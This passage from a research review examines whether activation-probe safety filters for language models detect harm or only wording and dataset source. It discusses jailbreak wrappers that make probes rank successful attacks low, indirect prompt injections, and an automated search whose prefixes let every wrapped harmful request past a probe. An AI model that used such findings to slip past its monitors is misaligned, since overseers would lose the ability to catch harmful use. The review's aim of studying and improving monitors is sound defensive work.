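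The reversal is easy to explain if the score and the model's refusals depend on some of the same cues. The model would then refuse bluntly worded harmful requests, which would score high, and answer those whose harm is less obvious, which would score low. The ranking was also reversed for the plain prompts, which fits this explanation, although there were only five successes. Luo and colleagues suggest that wrapping weakens the features the score relies on and separately changes whatever governs compliance. They call this a hypothesis because their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

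An operator could not exploit the reversal by blocking prompts with low scores, since harmless prompts have low scores too. Nor does including harmless prompts rescue the score as a predictor of outcome. Suppose that no wrapped harmless request drew a harmful answer, and that successful attacks were no easier to tell from harmless prompts than harmful requests were on average. The AUROC for outcome over all 200 wrapped prompts would then be at most

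(73 × 0.220 + 100 × 0.803) / 173 = 0.56,

where 73 is the number of failed attacks and 100 the number of harmless requests.

### Other measurements, models and judges

The reversal is not specific to the inserted vectors or to attention. Luo and colleagues found it again with four other measurements, all trained on the same intent labels. One used attention to the same region of the prompt without inserting anything. Another did not use attention and measured how strongly each layer's activation favoured refusal words over agreement words as the next token. Across the four, the AUROC for intent on wrapped prompts was between 0.751 and 0.828, and the AUROC for outcome was between 0.145 and 0.248.

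The result depends on which model answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 68 of the 100 plain harmful requests and 70 of the wrapped ones, so the wrappers made almost no difference. A score computed from Mistral's own attention had an outcome AUROC of 0.470, which is indistinguishable from chance. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the corresponding figure was 0.078, but only ten attacks succeeded. A reversal seems to require a model that refuses most harmful requests, as expected if refusals and the score depend on the same cues.

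Luo and colleagues also ran seven published attack methods against Llama and used two judges for each, which gave 14 comparisons. The outcome AUROC was clearly below chance in six and clearly above chance in none. These comparisons and nine others across models all draw on one pool of 200 requests, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The researchers estimate that all 23 are equivalent to about 2.5 independent comparisons. The AUROC was 0.359 on 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, which are more varied than the five templates.

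The judges disagreed about how many attacks succeeded. Qwen3-14B counted only 14 successes among the wrapped requests, all of them also among Llama Guard's 27, so the 27% success rate depends on the choice of judge. The outcome AUROC was again 0.220, so the reversal held under both judges. A third judge marked about 30% of plain refusals as successful attacks, and the researchers excluded it from their conclusions. No person checked the labels in a blinded audit.

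### Training on outcomes instead

Luo and colleagues tested whether a score trained on intent ranks outcomes badly because the model's internals contain little information about the outcome before it answers. They trained a second classifier on the same attention measurements, with the outcomes as labels, and kept all versions of a request in one fold. It reached an AUROC of 0.930 on the wrapped harmful requests, which suggests that the measurements do contain that information. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC was 0.497, about chance, so there was no sign of leakage.

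Some wrappers worked much better than others, so the figure of 0.930 should be compared with the roughly 0.77 that a predictor would reach using only each wrapper's success rate. The classifier clearly beat that baseline with Llama Guard's labels. With Qwen3's labels, it reached 0.883, but the 14 successes were too few to tell whether it had learned anything beyond the wrappers' success rates.

In a harder test, the researchers trained the classifier on four wrappers and tested it on the fifth. The AUROC was 0.875, with an interval from 0.800 to 0.939. A classifier for the WildJailbreak prompts reached 0.725, against 0.651 for one that used only weighted word counts from the prompt text. The advantage is small, but its interval, from 0.016 to 0.139, excludes zero. Llama's activations therefore hold some information about the outcome that word counts miss. The score trained on intent ranks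 outcomes backwards because it learned to predict intent, and training on outcome labels instead is enough to correct the ranking.

### Why the verse probes did worse

The safety probes in the verse study had AUROCs of only about 0.71 to 0.72, although they also used attention. One possible reason is that Sorokoletova and colleagues kept only the largest weight among 40 heads and averaged over groups of layers, while Luo and colleagues kept the heads separate. Heads differ a great deal in what their attention predicts. When Luo and colleagues scored each of Llama's 1,024 heads separately, most of those that ranked intent well ranked outcomes backwards. In 22 heads, more attention went with successful attacks, even after a strict correction for testing so many heads. Taking a maximum over all the heads at a layer would mix these opposite signals.

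Qwen3-14B's attention may also carry less information about its answers than Llama's does. Timing is an unlikely explanation, because Luo and colleagues measured attention before the answer began, while the verse study took its measurements during the answer, when the outcome should be easier to predict.

The wrappers probably explain much of the difference. The same five texts recur throughout the data, so a classifier can learn how each one affects the model, whereas every poem is different. On the varied prompts of WildJailbreak, the AUROC from separate heads was 0.725, almost the same as the 0.722 for verse. This may be a coincidence, because the models, prompts and judges all differ, but it suggests that keeping the heads separate would not by itself bring the verse probes close to 0.930. Head-by-head measurements on the poems would settle the question, but nobody has reported any.

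### Attacks that the probe has not seen

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes to predict whether an attack succeeded, using a much wider range of attacks. They applied 35 methods to 300 harmful requests, ran the prompts on five models, and used an automatic grader to label which attacks succeeded. The probes used the activation at the last prompt token, averaged over layers. Their accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two, on new prompts from the same methods with successes and failures balanced.

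Some of this accuracy could come from recognising the attack method, which is a matter of format. In a 2024 workshop version of the paper, Kirch, Field and Casper give each method's success rate for one model, Gemma-7B-IT. The best method worked 83% of the time, and the median was 4%. In their plot, activations group by attack method. The size of their test set implies about 1,100 total successes. If they drew the failures from all methods in proportion, a classifier that used only the attack method, and predicted success for the eight methods that worked at least 16% of the time, would be about 78% accurate on the balanced data. Their linear probe reached 93%, so it probably used more than the attack method. It might have recognised individual requests, because the paper describes a random split, which would put the same request in both the training and test sets, in different attacks.

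Testing a probe on an attack method left out of training means it can't benefit from recognising the method. In the workshop version, average accuracy then fell to 64% for linear probes and 59% for small neural networks, where guessing gives 50%. For some methods it was below 50%. The later version reports averages for linear probes from 41% for Qwen2.5-7B to 79% for Ministral-8B. These are harder to interpret, because for most methods the test appears to have used all 300 prompts without balancing successes and failures. If an attack works 20% of the time, a probe that predicts success for every prompt is 20% accurate, even if its scores rank the prompts perfectly and only the threshold is wrong. An AUROC for each method would have shown whether the probes ranked prompts badly or only had the wrong threshold.

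Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that probes learn to recognise the attack methods in their training data because this is the easiest way to predict which attacks there succeed. The attacks could still share a signal that the probes didn't learn, and Kirch and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that these probes may be unable to find universal features.

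The AUROC of 0.875 on an unseen wrapper does not contradict this. All five of Luo and colleagues' wrappers place a short written pretext around an unchanged request, while Kirch and colleagues' methods include disguised spelling, long series of example dialogues, and strings found by automated search. A classifier may work on a new pretext and still fail on a different kind of attack, and Luo and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

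### Where in the prompt the signal sits

Most filters of this type use the activation at the last prompt token. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) asked whether harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates escape these filters because the evidence of harm is at earlier tokens. He trained probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts for three models. He then tested them on new harmful requests, on the same requests inside jailbreak templates, and on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

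| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Wrapped harmful requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the wrapped requests but also flag more harmless prompts, which the probes already flag at a high rate. Giving the probes more capacity did not reliably help either. They first compress the activation to 64 numbers, and increasing that to 1,024 raised detection of wrapped requests from 72% to 78% for Llama but lowered it from 64% to 56% for OLMo3.

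Doda then applied the same probes at every token of the prompts they had missed. In 279 of the 696 misses, he could locate the original request inside the wrapped prompt. The highest score among the request's own tokens averaged about 0.95 or more for each model, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 at the last token. In all 279, the probe would have flagged the prompt at one or more of the request's tokens. He concludes that the evidence appears early but the probe can no longer detect it by the last token. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of activations at the end of the request and at the end of the template is consistent with this.

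The conclusion is plausible, but the high scores alone don't establish it. When Doda took the maximum over all tokens, the probes flagged every jailbreak prompt and every harmless XSTest prompt. For Llama, the maximum averaged 0.998 on XSTest, the same as on the hidden harmful requests. The probes were trained only on last tokens, and at other positions they seem to give high scores to almost anything. Showing that they detect harm at the request would require comparing harmful requests with harmless ones at the same place in the same wrapper.

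Doda's remedy uses the whole sequence of tokens. He fitted one statistical model to how activations change from token to token in plain harmful prompts and another to how they change in harmless prompts, then checked which fitted a new prompt better. This flagged 97% to 98% of the wrapped harmful requests and only 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts. But every wrapped prompt in the test was harmful, so the method may partly detect wrapping. He presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector. He did not collect the model's answers, so we don't know how many of the missed prompts would have drawn a harmful reply.

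### From a ranking to a filter

An AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a filter has to use a single threshold. Luo and colleagues chose theirs using only harmless prompts, setting it at the score that 5% of those prompts exceeded. On other harmless prompts from the same source, the false-positive rate was 5.7%. They then applied the filter to the 100 wrapped harmful requests.

| Nominal false-positive rate | Failed attacks blocked | Successful attacks blocked |
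|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.5% (31 of 73) | 14.8% (4 of 27) |
| 10% | 80.8% (59 of 73) | 29.6% (8 of 27) |

At the 5% setting, most of the blocked attacks would have failed anyway. Of the 65 harmful prompts that passed, 23 (35%) succeeded, compared with 27% before filtering, so a pass is not a sign of safety.

The filter still reduced the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23, and it blocked about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would if it blocked the same number of harmless prompts. The reversed ranking explains only part of the remaining 23. Luo and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the leakage to it at the 5% setting and about half at the 10% setting. At 5%, slightly more than half comes from requests that the filter would have missed even without a wrapper. A classifier trained on outcomes did much better. When it blocked the same number of prompts, only about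 6% of those that passed got a harmful answer, although the attacks came from wrappers it had seen in training.

Thresholds also transfer badly between datasets. A threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts was above every score in the JailbreakBench data, so the filter blocked nothing. On WildJailbreak, a version of the score that used all the heads ranked prompts by intent fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.850. But its 1% threshold flagged 0.2% of the harmless prompts and caught 3% of the harmful ones. The best threshold for the intended rate would have caught 25% of the harmful prompts.

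A filter's score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that nine in ten prompts scored 0.9 are harmful. Researchers often measure the expected calibration error, which groups prompts by score and averages the gap between the mean score and the actual share of harmful prompts in each group. For the all-heads score, the error was 0.045 on the original data and 0.366 on WildJailbreak. Luo and colleagues then applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts raw scores to better-calibrated ones, using only the original data. This cut the errors to 0.009 and 0.146. The AUROCs did not change because the curve preserves the order of the scores.

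Even a perfectly calibrated probe for harmful intent would not show whether the model will comply. A score of 0.9 would mean that a prompt has a 90% chance of being harmful, but the model might refuse nearly all such prompts.

### When harmful prompts are rare

Test sets often contain about as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, but real traffic may contain very few. Suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million prompts, 100 are harmful, and the filter flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are true is

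90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%.

If *π* is the share of prompts that are harmful, *r* the share of harmful prompts that the filter catches and *f* the false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are correct is *πr* / [*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*]. AUROC does not depend on *π*, so nearly all the alarms from a probe with an excellent AUROC can be false when *π* is small. Calibration depends on *π*. If a score of 0.9 is correct when half the prompts are harmful, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 0.09% when 1 in 10,000 prompts is harmful, assuming the distribution of scores within each class stays the same.

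The proportion is even smaller if we count only the attacks that would succeed. If the 100 harmful prompts in the million behaved like Luo and colleagues' wrapped requests, and the harmless ones like their calibration data, the filter at the 5% setting would raise about 57,000 alarms. Thirty-five of these would be for harmful requests, of which the model would have answered four.

In the first example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or 9 harmless prompts in 100,000, for half the alarms to be true. Most research datasets are too small to measure a rate that low. Luo and colleagues checked their threshold on 387 safe prompts. Even if none had set off the filter, the true rate could have been as high as about 0.8%, with 95% confidence.

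## Do accurate safety probes detect harm, or wording and source?

Luo and colleagues placed each wrapper around equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so their score could not separate the two by wrapper alone. Few training sets are balanced this way. Researchers usually take harmful prompts from one public collection and harmless prompts from another, and the collections also differ in length, phrasing and purpose. A probe trained on them can use those differences to reach almost perfect accuracy without detecting harm.

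### High accuracy that doesn't transfer

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Each probe was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, fitted to the last token's activation at the last layer. They then tested the probes on harmless prompts from Dolly and harmful prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench, three collections they had left out of training. The table gives the range of accuracy across seven models.

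| Harmful training set | Same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

When a test set contains only harmful prompts, accuracy equals recall, the share of harmful prompts that score above the threshold. Wang and colleagues report accuracy, not AUROC, so a value near zero may mean that the threshold doesn't suit the test prompts, and the probe may still score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones. Kirch and colleagues' tests on unseen attacks have the same ambiguity.

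The Dolly results show that a shifted threshold can't explain the whole failure, though it might explain much of it. If a probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, it would flag a larger share of the harmful ones at any threshold. Six of the seven probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions instead flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of HarmBench, but the difference was sometimes small. The probe for Gemma-3-27B flagged 10.2% of Dolly, 1.2% of AdvBench and none of HarmBench. The flagged Dolly prompts outscored nearly all of AdvBench, so the AUROC for AdvBench against Dolly can't be higher than about 0.90. It could be as low as 0.01, because results at one threshold don't show how the prompts below it were ranked.

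Sentence form may explain the reversal. Judging by its name, ForbiddenQuestions probably consists of questions, and Wang and colleagues classify Alpaca as an instruction-following dataset. If most of the harmful training prompts were questions and most of the harmless ones were commands, a probe could separate them by form alone. It would then pass harmful commands and flag harmless questions. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives one example from AdvBench, a command to suggest illegal ways of obtaining firearms, and one from Dolly, a question about the difference between hardwood and softwood. Both fit this explanation, but two examples are not enough to confirm it. Counting the questions and commands in each dataset would be an easy check.

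The cue was probably simple, whatever it was. In three models, probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, were already 94.2% to 97.9% accurate on the training collections. These probes transferred badly, detecting between 23.3% and 32.5% of AdvBench prompts.

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers on the same task, without using the language model. These classifiers count single words, or runs of two or three words, and compare how often each appears in harmful and harmless training prompts. Their accuracy on new prompts from the same collections was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. Word counts are therefore enough to tell most of these collections apart, so a probe's success at the same task doesn't show that it detects anything more. The comparison doesn't show that the probes rely on the same words, because two classifiers can reach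 similar scores in different ways.

### Harmless requests in familiar wording

To find out whether a probe relies on harm or wording, researchers need prompts that are worded like one class but belong to the other. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in a prompt with harmless ones and keep the grammar and length unchanged, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained new probes to separate harmless prompts from Alpaca or Dolly from prompts in one of four harmful collections, then tested them on the rewritten prompts. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless rewrites as harmful.

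GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites, keeping their meaning but changing the sentence pattern. The table gives results for the probes trained with Alpaca.

| Model | Harmful collection | Accuracy on original prompts | Harmless rewrites flagged | Flagged after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
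| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The rewrites are the strongest evidence in the study that the probes respond to wording. The difference between questions and commands can't fully explain this result, because AdvBench and Alpaca both seem to consist mainly of commands. The probes must detect finer features of the wording, such as the stock phrases of one collection. Harmful content also had some effect, since 8% to 37% of the rewrites moved to the harmless side when their harmful words were removed.

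In the training data, AdvBench's style appeared only in harmful prompts, so a boundary based on style fitted the data as well as one based on harm. The result shows what probes learn from such data, but it doesn't rule out a better signal in the activations.

The paraphrases are weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that the false alarms stopped because the sentence pattern was gone. But their earlier probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, including harmful ones, and the probes given the paraphrases may have done the same. Also paraphrasing the original harmful prompts would separate the two explanations. If the probes still flagged the paraphrased harmful prompts, they would be responding to harm in unfamiliar wording.

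Alarming words had a separate effect. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process". Doda's probes had also flagged many prompts from this set.

The models did far better when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was safe. Three models correctly labelled 96.5% to 100% of the prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes do not use that understanding. This is plausible, but the comparison leaves out XSTest and the harmless rewrites. A model that judged prompts by their alarming words could also have scored well on those four collections.

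### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin measured the effect of source on a larger scale, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. His label is broader than harmful intent and covers plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model. Indirect injections hide them in material the model reads for someone else, such as an email. After he merged two similar datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising which of these 11 a prompt came from was enough to label it.

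He trained a logistic regression on the activation at the end of the user's message. Ordinary cross-validation splits every dataset between training and testing, so a probe can benefit from recognising the source. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, he held out each dataset in turn, trained on the others, and tested on the one held out. The table compares the AUROCs.

| Model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
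|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

All four probes perform almost identically under cross-validation but differ in how well they transfer to new datasets. Single-class datasets don't fully explain the drop in accuracy on datasets left out of training. In five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, average accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower when Fomin left the tested dataset out of training.

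The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The probe on Llama's activations caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both contain plainly harmful requests. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which are instructions hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them.

In Fomin's results, the fixed threshold of 0.5 accounts for part of the loss in accuracy, since the best threshold was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another. But the probe also ranked examples poorly in some datasets. The AUROC within a left-out dataset ranged from 0.994 for SafeGuard to 0.655 for BIPIA, a set of indirect injections. No threshold would make the probe accurate on BIPIA.

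Leaving out one dataset can be a weak test. When Fomin left out AdvBench, the probe was still trained on plainly harmful requests from HarmBench. Its accuracy on plainly harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when he left out the whole category. He also found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them harmless, had exact duplicates in other datasets, so a prompt can remain in the training set even when its own dataset is left out.

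The test also can't show whether a probe relies on a cue that every dataset shares. If harmful prompts in all the datasets use words such as "bomb" or "steal", a keyword counter will transfer well. An AUROC of 0.912 shows that something useful carries over between datasets, but it could be vocabulary. A word-count classifier tested in the same way would show how much of that figure depends on the model's activations.

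### Which features depend on one dataset?

To examine what the probes had learned about source, Fomin next trained a separate classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was 89.1% accurate on Llama's activations and 96.6% accurate on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (here, about 47 of 131,072 per token). Guessing uniformly among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time, and always naming the largest, about 14%.

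To find the features that depended on a particular dataset, he compared their weights in the full probe with their weights after each dataset was missing from training. If *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of feature *j* in the full probe, and *w<sub>j</sub>*<sup>(−*i*)</sup> is its weight without dataset *i*, the feature's retention is

*r<sub>j</sub>* = min<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>*<sup>(−*i*)</sup> / *w<sub>j</sub>*.

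The table works through three invented features in a probe trained on datasets A, B and C.

| Feature | All datasets | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore your instructions" | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Email header | −1.5 | −1.4 | −0.1 | −1.5 | 0.07 |
| Exclamation mark | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.2 | −0.20 |

The first feature keeps at least 85% of its weight whichever dataset is left out. The email header's weight toward "harmless" comes almost entirely from dataset B, which might be a collection of office email. The exclamation mark's weight changes sign when dataset C is left out.

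Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or lower. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts in Llama and 22 (44%) in Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, the share is 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

A feature can have low retention and still be a reliable sign of an attack. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts lost their weight when Fomin removed Mosscap, which contains almost all the attempts to extract a password. A feature that correctly detected those attempts would also lose its weight, because hardly any examples would be left. Weights can also move between correlated features when the data change. Retention therefore measures dependence on a dataset, and someone still has to examine the feature to decide whether that dependence is a fault.

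Removing the 14 shortcuts lowered the average AUROC within mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap between cross-validation and the leave-one-dataset-out test.

He also tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, training against a second network trained to identify the dataset, and deleting the directions that identified it. Their effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 percentage points to a gain of 0.7, far too little to close the gap. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference, while deleting 16 identifying ones produced the largest loss. It raised accuracy on one set of email injections by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. The directions that reveal a prompt's source seem to overlap with those that help detect attacks, so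 a researcher can't simply remove the source information without affecting detection.

### Taking the words away

Another approach is to remove the words that mark a prompt as harmful. *The Illusion of Intent*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that this lowered the AUROC of linear probes from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several models. It interprets the drop as evidence that the probes rely strongly on surface wording.

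An AUROC below 0.10 means the ranking is reversed, whereas probes that had only lost their signal would have an AUROC of about 0.5. A reversal could happen if deletion affects only the harmful prompts. Suppose a probe adds 3 points for each alarming word and 0.1 for every word, alarming or not. A harmful prompt of 12 words, two of them alarming, scores 7.2, and a harmless prompt of the same length scores 1.2. Without its two alarming words, the harmful prompt scores 1.0, which is below the harmless one only because the deletion made it shorter.

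A more basic problem with deletion is that it removes evidence of harm along with the cue. Nobody could tell whether "How do I make a…?" is dangerous. A fair test keeps the vocabulary the same and changes the intent, as in "How do I stop someone stealing my car?" and "How do I steal a car without someone stopping me?", which share most of their words. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes training probes on such pairs and reports that this helped substantially in a pilot study.

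*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) contains evidence on both sides. It finds that streaming probes, which score a text as the model processes it, often flag harmless prompts containing sensitive biological terms. To reduce these false alarms, it trains probes to flag a text only when several parts of it contain evidence of harm. Yet probes trained on the original models also worked on models that researchers had fine-tuned to use simple ciphers, with an AUROC of up to 0.9885. Those probes can't have depended on the spelling of particular words, but they could still have depended on the words themselves, because a model that can read a cipher may recover the word "toxin" internally and produce much the same activation.

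### Two harmless collections

Researchers can test for sensitivity to source without rewriting any prompts. They run a probe trained to detect harm on two harmless collections and calculate how well its score separates them. If the probe responds only to harm, its AUROC should be about 0.5.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did this with two probes on Vicuna-7B, a chat model.

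| AUROC | Early-layer probe | Middle-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful against harmless prompts | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| One harmless collection against another | 0.866 | 0.792 |

The early-layer probe was better at separating the harmless collections than at its training task, and Alotaibi and Ahmed describe it as largely a topic detector. The middle-layer probe did detect harm. Differences between sources can't easily explain its score of 0.933, because the harmful and harmless prompts in that test came from the same benchmark. But its output also varied with source, since it scored 0.792 at separating the harmless collections, well above chance.

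A value above 0.5 shows that the probe's score varies for reasons other than the label, but those reasons may still be relevant to harm. If one harmless collection contains questions about locks and poisons and the other contains questions about recipes, a reasonable estimate of risk would be higher for the first. The variation still matters in practice. When Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe's threshold to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in the benchmark.

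### Comparing probes with text classifiers

These results count against treating a probe's accuracy as evidence that it detects harm. A developer choosing a filter, however, wants to know whether a probe works better than the alternatives. Fomin compared his probe on Llama-3.1-8B with three systems that work from the text: PromptGuard 2, a small classifier for jailbreaks and injections; Llama Guard 3, a larger classifier for unsafe content; and Llama-3.1-8B itself, asked to judge the prompt. He set the probe's threshold to match each system's false-positive rate and always left the tested dataset out of the probe's training. Each cell gives the share of attacks caught by the text system, then by the probe.

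| System | False-positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7 / 45.8 | 48.5 / 20.4 | 37.3 / 20.5 | 100.0 / 11.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4 / 63.9 | 28.9 / 55.6 | 27.4 / 60.4 | 15.2 / 54.1 |
| Llama as judge | 4.4% | 85.8 / 67.0 | 60.0 / 62.7 | 7.1 / 64.9 | 31.8 / 63.4 |

The probe caught far more injections than Llama Guard 3 or the judge. It also caught 94.5% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the judge caught 21.5%. Fomin writes that the probe leads all three systems on indirect injections, but in his own figures PromptGuard 2 is ahead when the two are compared at PromptGuard 2's very low false-positive rate.

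Some of the probe's lead over the judge comes from the judge's instructions. With three worked examples in its prompt, the judge caught 46.0% of indirect injections at a false-positive rate of 3.5%. The probe caught 68.2% at about the same false-positive rate, a much smaller lead than before.

Llama Guard 3 and the judge both did much better than the probe on plainly harmful requests. Llama Guard's developers trained it to detect those requests, not instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe did best relative to these two systems on attacks that tend to have a distinctive form. Relying partly on form would produce this pattern, but so would the probe's training on similar attacks from other datasets.

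### Asking the model before reading its activations

A model that can judge a prompt when asked may not compute that judgement otherwise. Prompted probing therefore adds a question to the text and probes the activations that follow. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested the method at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. To detect violence, for example, Tillman and Mossing put a passage in a template that ended by asking whether the passage contained violence, and took the activation from the end of the prompt.

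Tillman and Mossing's main safety dataset had 2,610 passages labelled by experts. They trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, trained probes on conversations and tested them on other text, and ran both tests in reverse. Prompting helped most when the language or type of text differed between training and testing, and when training data were scarce. They found that asking the model was a reasonable alternative to probes, but that probes could do substantially better with enough labelled examples.

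A question about violence could help because it tells the model what to look for, or because any question makes the model prepare a decision. David and Fomin (2026) separated these explanations in *Prompted to Discriminate* by adding short texts after the user's message. They tested probes on three models with the leave-one-dataset-out method. One text asked the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. Another asked it to choose between classes A and B without defining them. Others told it to read carefully or mentioned that the ocean covers most of the planet. The table shows the change in AUROC, in points out of 100, from a probe with no added text, averaged over nine datasets.

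| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| "Read carefully" | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

The meaningless labels improved the ranking about as much as the real ones, so it is hard to argue that the improvement comes from the model judging malice as instructed. David and Fomin say only that asking for a classification makes the activations easier to separate across datasets, and they do not know why. They do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness.

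The real labels did help at a strict threshold. When 1% of harmless prompts were flagged, the probe on Llama detected about 31% of attacks with no text added to the prompt, 22% with the meaningless A/B labels and 51% with the real labels. The real labels also did best on Gemma, but on Qwen they did almost the same as A/B. Recall at this threshold is noisy because it depends on a few high-scoring harmless prompts, but the real labels beat A/B on all nine datasets for both Llama and Gemma.

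Source may still contribute to these scores. David and Fomin compared the malicious prompts in each left-out dataset with one shared pool of harmless prompts, most of them ordinary chat requests. A probe could therefore reach a high AUROC by detecting that a prompt did not look like ordinary chat.

### Does a monitor need the concept of harm?

For a company that runs a chat service, a monitor is good if it stops attacks without blocking many ordinary users, even if it doesn't detect harm itself. If attackers hide instructions in tool outputs and legitimate outputs never have that form, a probe that recognises the form will work. Spam filters have long relied on cues unrelated to why spam is unwanted.

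Probes also need little computation, because they use activations that the model computes anyway. David and Fomin cite an estimate that a probe takes about a millionth of the computation of a separate language-model monitor. A developer can run a probe on every prompt and send only the uncertain cases to a slower system. Even an imperfect cue is then useful, provided that the slower system corrects many of the mistakes.

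Google and Anthropic have both worked on probes for real use. David and Fomin tested the kind of probe that Google developed for Gemini, which combines information from many tokens instead of relying on the last one. On Llama, before any instruction was added, this raised the average AUROC on left-out datasets from about 0.90 to between 0.92 and 0.93. Such gains make a better monitor, but they don't show what the probe detects, because AUROC can rise when a probe finds more of the same cues. Fomin points out that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers address attackers who adapt to the defence, which his own test leaves out.

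What a probe relies on matters mainly because attackers can change their wording. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can avoid alarming words, stock phrases or a familiar sentence pattern, but he can't give up the harmful purpose. A cue he can remove without giving up what he wants is a poor basis for a filter, however well it predicts harm in existing datasets. Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly harmful prompts. They then ran an automated search that placed combinations of harmless-sounding sentences before the same requests, and the probe blocked none of the 300 resulting prompts. A probe that reliably detected harm should have flagged them, since the requests had not changed.

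Honest users can also write prompts that contain the cue but are harmless. Biologists write about toxins and programmers write about killing processes, and a filter that reacts to vocabulary will block them at a rate far above its average false-positive rate. Developers can find such groups by measuring the false-positive rate separately for each source of traffic, and relying on the cue may be acceptable if the rate is low for every source.

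A probe that detected the model's internal representation of harm would avoid some of these failures, but it would still miss any harmful request that the model represents as harmless. Developers therefore have to measure error rates on new sources and against adaptive attackers, whatever the probe detects. Those measurements can justify using the probe as a monitor, but showing that the model represents harm requires data in which harm varies independently of wording and source.

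## Which experimental designs separate format from the property of interest?

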